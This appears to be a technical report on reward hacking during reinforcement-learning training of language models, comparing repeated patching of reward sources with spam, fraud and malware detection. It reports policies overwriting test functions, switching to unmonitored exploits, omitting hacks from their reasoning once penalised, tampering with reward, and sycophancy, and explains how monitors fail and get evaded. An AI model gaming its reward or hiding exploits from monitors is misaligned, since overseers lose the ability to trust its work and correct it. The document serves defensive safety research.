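| Correction | Date | Time since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Late on 27 April 2025 | About 3 days |
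| Return to the previous version | 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| New model trained with a sycophancy score in its reward | 7 August | 15 weeks |

Detection took about three days counting from the rollout, and longer counting from the testers' warnings or from GG in late March. A released model's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, so the fault did not spread through further training over the weekend. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and many of them could encounter the fault before the rollback finished.

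Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it changed the prompt within hours and rolled back the model within about two days. The prompt change was a stopgap, since OpenAI says prompts affect outputs less than further training does. The rollback needed little new validation because GG, the restored version, had already been in use for weeks. GG was also sycophantic, but OpenAI had not rejected it for that during those weeks.

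Correcting the reward and the evaluations took months. OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process by 2 May and published scores with GPT-5 in August. Work on related harms took longer, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced inadequate responses to users in distress by 65–80%.

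## What spam, fraud and malware detection show

Email providers, banks and antivirus companies have spent more than two decades updating detectors against people who change tactics to evade them. Researchers in these fields have measured things that AI developers rarely report, such as how much a detector's performance declines without updates and how many labels it takes to restore it. Several of their practices also work for reward sources, although a policy in training is harder to contain than a spammer in some respects and easier in others.

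### Spam filtering as a game

Early statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began to add ordinary words to their messages and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works.

The filter gives each word a score, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. If $\text{gap}(x)$ is the amount by which message $x$ exceeds the threshold, the spammer looks for the cheapest altered message $x'$ that gets through:

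$$\min_{x'} W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(x') \le 0$$

$W(x,x')$ is the cost of the changes. The spammer makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

Suppose a message's spam score is 3 above the filter's threshold, delivery adds 20 to the spammer's payoff, and each added word subtracts 1. If each innocent word lowers the score by 0.5, six words are enough and the spammer adds them. If each lowers it by only 0.1, the spammer would need 30 words, which would subtract more than delivery adds, so the spammer leaves them out.

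Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message, it missed all 481. They then built a filter designed for such changes. For each message, it calculates which spam messages the spammer could have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. This filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, whereas a real defender has to guess them.

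Methods that only track change over time don't fully solve this problem, because spammers change their messages in response to the filter. A policy's outputs similarly change in response to its reward, so updating the reward source also influences what the policy does next.

When the researchers repeated the game, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter learned to associate the added words with spam, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then began treating them as harmless, and the spammer used them again. The game never settled, although Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simpler version always has a stable solution. Keeping old exploits in a reward model's training data guards against this kind of cycle.

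### Attack and response at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that checked 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. The paper divides each contest with an attacker into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Who is in control | Defender's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs unnoticed | Attacker | Shorten it |
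| Detect | The defender has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten it |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Defender | Lengthen it |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Defender | Lengthen it |

The attack and detect phases together correspond to turnaround. The other two phases determine how long a repair lasts. If turnaround is 20 steps and each repair lasts 80, the policy trains on a faulty reward 20% of the time. Either halving the turnaround or making repairs last twice as long would reduce this to 11%.

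However, a faster response also limits how far each exploit spreads. In the earlier growth example, an exploit that starts at 0.01% of outputs reaches 23% after 80 steps but only 0.5% after 40. Phishing on Facebook grew in a similar way, because attackers used stolen accounts to steal more. In one case, the number of messages rose rapidly until the system detected the attack in the eighth hour.

Stein and colleagues therefore put speed ahead of accuracy. They would prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

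To make repairs last, defenders favoured signals that were hard for attackers to change. Phishers could easily disguise the text of their messages with punctuation, HTML tags and images. When Facebook began to use the senders' internet addresses as well, phishers had to route their messages through networks of hijacked computers. Similarly, a policy trained on a coding task can easily change a phrase in its output, but faking correct results on new inputs is much harder.

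### How malware detectors decay

Published malware detectors often seem almost perfect because researchers split their data at random, so a detector can train on programs that appeared after the ones in its test. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) instead trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. The dataset contained 129,728 apps, about 10% of them malicious.

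The F1 score combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that a detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. With the usual random split into training and test data, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. On apps newer than those they were trained on, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Developers could make the same mistake with a reward model by testing it on a random sample of the comparisons they have just collected. Testing it on outputs from a later version of the policy is more realistic.

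Pendlebury and colleagues then updated DREBIN every month with labels for the apps it was least certain about.

| Apps labelled over two years | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 |

An average company could label an estimated 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 709 apps would take nine days, while labelling all of them would take 900 days, longer than the two-year test. The supply has since grown, and *CITADEL* (2025) reports nearly 300,000 new malicious Android apps a month.

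Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, ran a similar test on 1.5 million Windows programs. The F1 score averaged 0.66 without retraining and was 0.91 with every program labelled. The table shows how the score depended on which programs the simulated analysts labelled each month.

| Programs chosen for labelling | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 10% labelled |
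|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Most uncertain | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Uncertain and varied | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

With few labels, choosing programs to label at random worked much better than choosing the ones the detector was most uncertain about, probably because a detector can be confidently wrong about a new kind of malware, so selecting by uncertainty misses it. But on Android apps, labeling a random 1% did no better than not updating the detector. Choosing uncertain but varied examples was safer across both datasets.

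Retraining a detector on its own confident verdicts, with no new human labels, lowered the F1 score on the Windows programs from 0.66 to between 0.55 and 0.61, because the detector learned to repeat its own mistakes. Adding a few such verdicts helped when labels for 1–2% of the programs had already corrected the detector. A team that lets a judge label its own training data should expect the same risk and include some labels from an independent source.

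*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, found that even regular retraining doesn't guarantee steady performance. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and D'Onghia, 2025) reports that modern systems also set uncertain cases aside. When Pendlebury and colleagues did this with DREBIN, its average score rose to 0.72 without any new labels, but this left 10,283 apps for people to inspect, which would take more than four months at 80 a day.

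### Delayed and selective fraud labels

Banks soon find out whether the few transactions they investigate are fraudulent, but it takes longer for the rest. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) studied European card payments. Its larger dataset had about 160,000 transactions and 304 frauds a day. In the experiments, investigators could check only the 100 transactions that the model rated riskiest. Labels for the rest arrived after seven days, when any transaction that the customer had not reported counted as genuine.

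The researchers compared ways to learn from these two kinds of label, measuring the share of the 100 daily alerts that were really fraud.

| Training data | Share of alerts that were fraud |
|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 56.3% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% |
| Separate models for each kind, averaged | 69.7% |

Pooling the labels worked poorly because roughly 2.6 million older labels outweighed about 700 recent ones from investigators. Averaging two models gave the investigators' labels more influence. A team that retrains a reward model could have the same problem if it mixes a few comparisons that show a new exploit into a large, older dataset.

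The delayed labels also contain a systematic error, since a fraud that both investigators and the customer miss enters the next training set as genuine. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title as Dalvi's, describes how fraudsters may switch from one large payment to many small ones once they learn that large payments attract attention. Suppose they make 100 small payments, the model rates none as risky, and customers report 30. A week later, the training set contains 30 labeled as fraud and 70 labeled as genuine. A model trained on this set will give similar payments about a 30% chance of being fraud, even if all of them are. If that is below the cutoff for investigation, the error continues.

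Blocked payments cause the opposite problem. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank never finds out whether a payment it blocked as fraudulent was genuine, so its false alarms can also enter the training data labeled as fraud.

Reward models can inherit the same kind of error. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, they treated a reply as good if it scored highly under the old model and triggered no known penalty. A reply that used an unnoticed exploit could meet both conditions and enter the new data as preferred.

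One remedy is to check some transactions that don't look suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who always investigate the highest-scoring claims may never learn about new kinds of fraud. But when fraud is rare, random checks seldom find any. In the data above, checking 100 random transactions a day would find a fraud about once every five days. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites an experiment on card payments in which checking the payments most likely to be fraudulent also improved the model most. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, add that investigators would ignore requests to check harmless-looking payments, since each check would take time away from a riskier payment.

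### Practices that carry over

Payment companies combine rules they can change quickly with models that take longer to update. In the system Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators write simple rules to block obvious fraud and add more when they see a new tactic. A statistical model covers subtler patterns. Facebook also used several layers, each slower than the last but able to use more data.

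| Update | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Facebook's counts, such as how often users posted a link in the past hour | 10–15 milliseconds |
| Facebook's more complex calculations on links and internet addresses | 5–10 seconds |
| Facebook's analysis of a full day's activity | 1 day |
| Retraining a card-fraud model | 1 day |
| Labels for payments that nobody investigated | A week to a month |
| Relabelling and retraining a malware detector | 1 month |

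A developer can likewise add a rough rule that gives a known exploit no reward while engineers prepare a proper repair. If honest attempts succeed with probability $q$ and the exploit otherwise always passes, the rule only has to catch more than $1-q$ of the exploit's uses for the exploit to start declining. Catching 60% is enough on tasks that the policy solves half the time, but on tasks that it solves 10% of the time, the rule has to catch over 90%. This assumes that the rule misses uses at random. If it always misses one version of the exploit, that version keeps its full reward and spreads.

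Random review is much more practical in training than in banking, because a model can do most of the reading and the exploits worth worrying about are often more common than card fraud. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs also shows how much a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and 900 of those are real exploits. If a review of 1,000 random unflagged outputs finds ten exploits, there are probably about 990 among all 99,000 unflagged outputs, so the monitor catches less than half. This estimate is not very informative unless the reviewer is better than the monitor or independent of it.

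Facebook measured its classifiers in a related way, by withholding its response from a small group of users and watching what happened. Model developers have an easier option, because they can score the same output with and without a new rule, and can still read an output that receives no reward. They can therefore check false alarms directly, which a bank can't do with blocked payments.

Facebook's practice of hiding its response is harder to copy. The company let a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so the attacker might not realise that anything had changed. A developer can't hide a penalty from a policy, because training changes the policy only through the reward. An exploit that still appeared to succeed would earn reward and keep becoming more common.

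Developers can, however, keep some detectors out of the reward and use them only to raise alarms or compare checkpoints, which limits how much the policy can adapt to them. Choosing the best of eight checkpoints with a hidden detector reveals at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, while a pass-or-fail reward on 512 outputs can reveal up to 512 answers at every step. The protection weakens if developers use the detector for many choices or add it to the reward after an alarm.

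A defender can also do more than accept or block. Stripe, a payments company, says in *How we built it* that its system decides in under 100 milliseconds whether to allow a payment, block it or send it for extra checks. During training, a developer could reward clearly honest outputs, give confirmed exploits no reward and hold doubtful outputs until a slower judge has scored them. Discarding the doubtful ones could teach the policy to produce them on hard tasks, as happened when Cursor discarded broken tool calls.

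### Where the analogy fails

A policy gets far more feedback than most attackers do. According to the news site 150sec, early spammers had no reliable way to tell which tactics worked, because their messages disappeared. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) criticised earlier work for assuming that attackers know the filter perfectly, and studied how attackers could learn about it by testing it. That testing takes time, accounts or money, and a defender can limit it.

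Every output gets a score during training, so the policy can adapt closely to a verifier it never sees. A long training run may therefore resemble the simulated spammer's defeat of the filter on all 481 messages more than the slower decay of malware detectors. A malware detector can stay useful for months without an update, while the exploit in the growth example takes over in less than a day.

A developer, however, has much more control over a policy than Facebook has over its attackers. Facebook has to respond while the attack continues, and it can't make attackers forget a trick that worked. A developer can pause the run, read everything the policy wrote, test a repair on the exact outputs that used the exploit, and restore a checkpoint from before the policy learned it. These options make a slow repair tolerable, but only if someone has noticed the exploit. Using them also delays training,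 so a team can't pause for every suspicion.

Spammers also want to make money, so their messages must still advertise something after they disguise them, and they may give up if evasion costs more than it earns. Stein and colleagues aimed to defeat attacks by making them unprofitable. A policy in training has no product to sell, so a response with almost no content can still earn reward. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained could earn full reward for writing only "Solution".

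When an exploit stops earning reward, training shifts the policy towards whatever else earns the most reward among the outputs it still produces. This can help the developer, because the best remaining option may be to do the task as intended, whereas a blocked spammer is unlikely to take up honest work. But if another exploit earns more reward than doing the task as intended, training will shift the policy towards that exploit instead.

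## Whether repeated patching converges

Repeated patching converges if a team eventually runs out of exploits to fix and the policy then does the task as intended. Convergence is plausible for a verifier that checks results in code, on tasks the policy can already do. It is much less likely for judges and reward models, where a new attack can work even after many rounds of repair. A patch can also push the policy towards exploits that the team can't detect, so a fall in detected exploits doesn't always mean less reward hacking.

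### The argument for convergence

The optimistic case rests on four premises:

1. The number of exploits is finite.
2. Each repair is permanent.
3. No repair opens a new exploit.
4. Once the exploits are gone, honest work is the cheapest way to earn reward.

If repairs last and never open new exploits, a list of 100 exploits takes at most 100 repairs. If each repair opens $m$ new exploits on average and $m$ is below 1, the team still finishes, but it needs $100/(1-m)$ repairs in total, which is about 143 when $m$ is 0.3 and 1,000 when $m$ is 0.9. If $m$ is 1 or more, the list does not get shorter on average.

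Some evidence fits slow convergence. Overoptimisation shrank in each of the four rounds Wolf and colleagues ran, and the hacker-fixer loop was still lowering attack success in its fifteenth round, though by less and less. But both results also fit a process that levels off well above zero.

### Whether exploits run out

Any limit on output length makes the number of possible exploits finite, but still far too large for a team to fix them one by one. The number of exploits each repair removes matters more. Running tests in a clean container blocks many kinds of tampering at once, whereas a retrained judge may block only the exploits it was trained on and close variants.

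*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but it loses to the cyclic attack, in which the attacker captures a ring of connected stones that KataGo has formed and failed to defend in time. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this mistake. The researchers ran nine rounds of repair. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.

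The final KataGo still usually beat every attacker it had trained against, because its training data included games from all the earlier rounds. But the attacker from the last round, which trained against this final version, won 42% of games even when KataGo used a very deep search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for KataGo, won 81% when KataGo used a shallower search. Both attackers used new versions of the cyclic attack. The differences between versions look minor to people, but KataGo's defence against one version did not carry over to the next.

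The study also shows how a team can stop patching too early. Three of the nine attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look secure. The last attacker beat all three versions, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training. The hacker-fixer loop could also stop too early, because it ends after three failed attacks in a row.

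Nine rounds of repair made it harder to train a new attacker when KataGo searched deeply. Because KataGo is a neural network, the result is better evidence about judges and reward models than about tests written in code. Unlike a Go attacker, which can only win by beating KataGo, a policy can also earn reward by doing its task.

### Repairs that create new exploits

When a monitor's verdict changes the reward, the monitor becomes part of the reward source, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Steering RL Training* compares several monitors on programming problems where the policy, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the policy learned to do so within about 80–100 steps and hacked 79% of the evaluation problems by the end of training. For flagged outputs, the researchers tried either subtracting a penalty from the reward or leaving the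 outputs out of the update.

With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero with the penalty and at 0.9% with the exclusion, and the policy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Patching can therefore succeed when there is one main loophole and the monitor catches every use of it.

A monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward. One monitor, which read the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, but the model didn't learn to hack in any of the three runs that used this monitor with a penalty. Another monitor was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random, and the model did learn to hack in one of its three penalty runs.

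In the runs where hacking emerged, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten and last ten steps. In the other runs, it barely fell, or rose slightly. In one run with a language model as the monitor, the policy's answers grew unusually long. The monitor was worse at judging long answers, so it missed more hacks. Longer answers had not increased the reward before the monitor was added to it, so adding the monitor created a new way to gain reward. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from very few runs.

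### Displacement

Removing one exploit can cause displacement, in which the policy switches to another exploit instead of doing the task. Under a pass-or-fail reward, doing the task properly can at best earn the same reward as an exploit that always passes, and training usually doesn't penalize effort.

The growth model shows how this can happen. Suppose honest attempts pass half the time, and exploits A and B always pass. A starts at 1% of outputs and B at 0.01%. Both gain on honest work at the same rate, so B is at 0.5% when A reaches half of outputs. The team then repairs the tests so that A earns no reward. If each exploit's log-odds relative to honest work change by 0.1 per step, A falls to 0.5% over the next 46 steps while B rises to half. If the team tracked only A, the repair would appear to have completely succeeded.

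*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of displacement in Qwen3-8B. The model had to return both a solution to a number puzzle and the test that checked it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the rule that it may use each number only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor recognised only the first of these cheats.

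| Exploit | Before reinforcement learning | After training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Test that always passes (monitored) | 2.0% | 0% |
| Deleted rule (not monitored) | 1.6% | about 26% |

Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A team that relied on this monitor could conclude that the policy never cheated.

Excluding flagged outputs from training did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a much smaller model in six simple environments. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed", and penalising flagged answers taught the model to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, penalising flagged outputs and excluding them both left high rates of hacking that the monitor could not detect. The researchers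 chose environments in which they expected this to happen, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. In less controlled evidence from Dynalize, retraining the reward model on known faults led to a list of mostly different faults.

### Removing easy exploits first

A team with many exploits to patch might start with those the policy finds most easily. EleutherAI built a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, partly to test whether patching the easy exploits prevents hacking when harder ones remain. It has not reported an answer, because its Qwen models learned to hack too slowly under reinforcement learning for a useful test.

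Its fine-tuning experiments suggest that whether repeated patching converges depends on the model. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt did not ask for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. Both reached about 35% when the prompt asked for hacks, so the models differed more in how readily they hacked unprompted than in their ability to hack.

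For a model like GPT-OSS, a late repair may remove an easy exploit but leave a general tendency to look for others, which is a reason to remove easy exploits before training starts. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues that supports this. Models that first learned milder forms of gaming became more likely to exploit their evaluators in later environments, and some went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to do so.

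However, the example with exploits A and B suggests that removing an easy exploit can make the policy more likely to use a hidden one, since B stayed rare as long as A earned reward. Early removal works best if the team also searches for the exploits that the policy would turn to next.

### Exploits the policy stops mentioning

A policy can also respond to a penalty by hiding an exploit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results.

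| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A team that counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though hacking probably increased. If the solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to about 46 and openly discussed ones falling by only about 10%.

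In a similar run where the reward source could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though the evidence comes from one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

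Models can also leave hacking out of their reasoning for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the models still hacked, but their reasoning described solving the problem honestly.

### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of retraining that gives more precise conditions for convergence. It covers predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A reward source likewise changes the outputs it scores.

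Let $\theta_t$ be the reward source's settings in round $t$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ the outputs that the policy produces in response. The team retrains on those outputs:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on output $z$. The process has reached a stable point, $\theta^*$, when retraining returns the same settings. Three constants determine whether it gets there:

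- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the outputs can shift when the settings change by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error changes with the outputs or the settings.
- $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round then shrinks the distance to it by at least a fixed factor:

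$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^* \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert$$

The table shows the largest distance that this formula allows, starting from 1.

| Rounds of retraining | $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.2 |

With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. With a ratio of 1.2, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. Retraining might still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does.

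They also simulated about 18,000 loan applicants who could change three of their details, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining the bank's model settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their details only slightly in response to it, but failed to settle when they responded strongly.

Old data can lower the ratio. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share $\alpha$ of the data does not respond to the model, the ratio is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. If a quarter of the data is fixed, a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.9 and retraining converges. Keeping old comparisons in a reward model's training set may have a similar effect, though they contain no information about new exploits.

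### Why a policy may break the theorem's conditions

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. A neural network's error doesn't have the simple bowl shape that $\gamma$ requires, so the theorem does not strictly apply to most judges and reward models.

Heavy training can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose two exploits start out equally common and score 1.00 and 0.99, and training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{k\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first's score minus the second's and $k$ grows with the amount of training. A patch then lowers the first exploit's score by 0.02. With light training ($k=10$), the first exploit's share of the two falls from 52% to 48%. With heavy training ($k=1000$), it falls from over 99.99%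 to under 0.01%. Repeated patching that converges against a lightly trained policy may therefore not converge against a heavily trained one.

Such jumps can prevent a stable point from existing. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that a certain phrase indicates an exploit. If its estimate is at least 50%, the policy stops using the phrase in exploits, so the phrase is harmless in the next round of data. The judge then lowers its estimate to zero, the policy uses the phrase in exploits again, and the next estimate is 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. An estimate of one half would have a quarter of the squared error of either extreme, but retraining never reaches it. The simulated spam filter went through a similar cycle.

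Second, the theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same data, but the data a policy produces also depends on what it learned earlier in training. For example, when Beigi, Jin and Huang restored their faulty tests, hacking returned much faster than it had first emerged. Restarting the policy from its original weights in every round would remove this dependence, which may partly explain why restarts worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

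### Settling on a shared shortcut

Even if retraining converges, the result may be bad. Convergence only means that the reward source agrees with raters about the outputs of the model trained on it. If raters approve of outputs that contain a persuasive error, retraining can converge even when every output contains that error.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point is within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the best settings, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the error changes with the outputs, so the two are close when sensitivity is low. The guarantee weakens as sensitivity rises, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst settings available when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1.

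Repeated retraining can converge to the setting with the highest error. Suppose the error is $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, where $\theta$ is the setting being retrained and $z$ represents the outputs, which respond as $z = 0.8\,\theta$. For a fixed $z$, the error is lowest at $\theta = z$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 and $\theta$ converges to zero. But once the outputs have responded, the error is $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. Each round therefore reduces the error on the latest data but increases the error after the outputs respond.

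Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that evaluators and policies often end up "converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". A judge that can assess only part of the task leaves the policy free to neglect the rest, and retraining the judge on the policy's outputs doesn't help if it can't detect what is missing. To the team, this looks like success because the scores are high and each round finds less to fix. Only evidence from outside the loop, such as verified outcomes or an independent detector, can distinguish shared blind spots from real convergence.

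### Confining what the policy learns from exploits

A team can also leave the reward for an exploit in place during training and afterwards remove what the policy learned from it. Ward and colleagues call their version of this GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze the model's original weights and add two small sets of parameters, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. When the monitor flags an output, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Training on other outputs updates both adapters. At the end, they delete the forget adapter.

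The monitor never changes the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the policy's reward. Because the final model has to work without the forget adapter, training also includes separate problems that have no exploits, on which only the retain adapter is active.

On the number puzzles, the model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of outputs while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, all types of hacking fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning, matching the best alternatives. When every output updated both adapters, deleting one still left hacking at about 22%, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

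The unmonitored exploits never became common during training, probably because the policy already had an exploit that earned high reward. Exploit B stayed rare for the same reason while exploit A still earned reward. But in some of the simple environments, the policy used undetected exploits throughout training, and GRAFT still suppressed them. The researchers suggest that the forget adapter may have absorbed much of the learning from those exploits too, though they consider the evidence weak.

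GRAFT has several limitations:

- The largest model in the reinforcement learning tests had 8 billion parameters and gave single answers instead of working through long tasks.
- The monitors followed simple rules. Language-model monitors may make different kinds of mistakes.
- Undetected exploits still update the retain adapter, so some hacking can survive.
- If the policy comes to use exploits in every output, it has no honest work to learn from.
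- GRAFT often left the model worse at the intended task than a reward penalty did.

A larger test used Qwen3-32B but fine-tuned it on fixed examples, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT hacked none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest examples hacked roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most methods kept hacking below about 5%, so GRAFT's advantage was unclear. Each method had only one run.

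The policy also keeps hacking while GRAFT trains it. That may be acceptable for number puzzles, but GRAFT would be a poor choice when the exploits could damage real systems.

### Stopping early

Displacement takes time, so a team can stop training before the next exploit spreads. The checkpoint it restarts from matters more than when it stops. In the example with exploits A and B, the team repaired the tests when A made up half of outputs. If training continues from there, the combined share of A and B is lowest after 23 steps, when it is still about 17%. If the team instead returns to the checkpoint where A was at 1%, B starts at 0.01% and needs 46 steps to reach 1%, which gives the team time for some useful training before it has to stop again.

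Stopping early also limits sensitivity, since the policy has less time to turn small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. But it gives up the progress that further training could make. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, for example, adding penalties during training produced a better model than stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have.

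To stop at the right time, the team needs a measure of quality that the policy has not been training against.

### Keeping some detectors out of the reward

Google chose not to penalise written reasoning, which is one way to keep a detector out of the reward. A monitor can still check that reasoning for signs of hacking.

The policy may still learn to evade a withheld detector if that detector resembles one in the reward. Suppose the detector in the reward catches 70% of an exploit's uses. The withheld detector catches 95% of the uses that the first one catches but only 20% of those it misses, or about 73% overall. Once training has eliminated the uses that the first detector catches, the withheld detector catches only 20% of what remains. If the two detectors made independent mistakes, it would still catch 73%. Before training, a team should test a withheld detector on exploits that the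 reward's own detectors miss, instead of relying on its overall catch rate.

EleutherAI proposes another kind of withheld detector, "canaries", which are easily hackable problems in an evaluation set. An increase in hacking on them could show that the policy is learning to look for exploits in general, but EleutherAI has not reported a test of this. Canaries would probably work better for models like GPT-OSS, which carried hacking over to new exploits, than for the Qwen models, which rarely did so unless asked.

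A good detector can stop an exploit from spreading when it is part of the reward, so withholding every detector from the reward would be a mistake. In *Steering RL Training*, the perfect monitor and the activation monitor both did this when paired with a penalty. Ward and colleagues recommend weighing the risk that a policy will learn to evade a monitor against the benefit of more effective training. A team with several monitors can use some to set rewards and others to route updates. Checks that are hard to fake are good candidates for the reward, while a monitor that relies on the policy's reasoning or style is more useful outside it.
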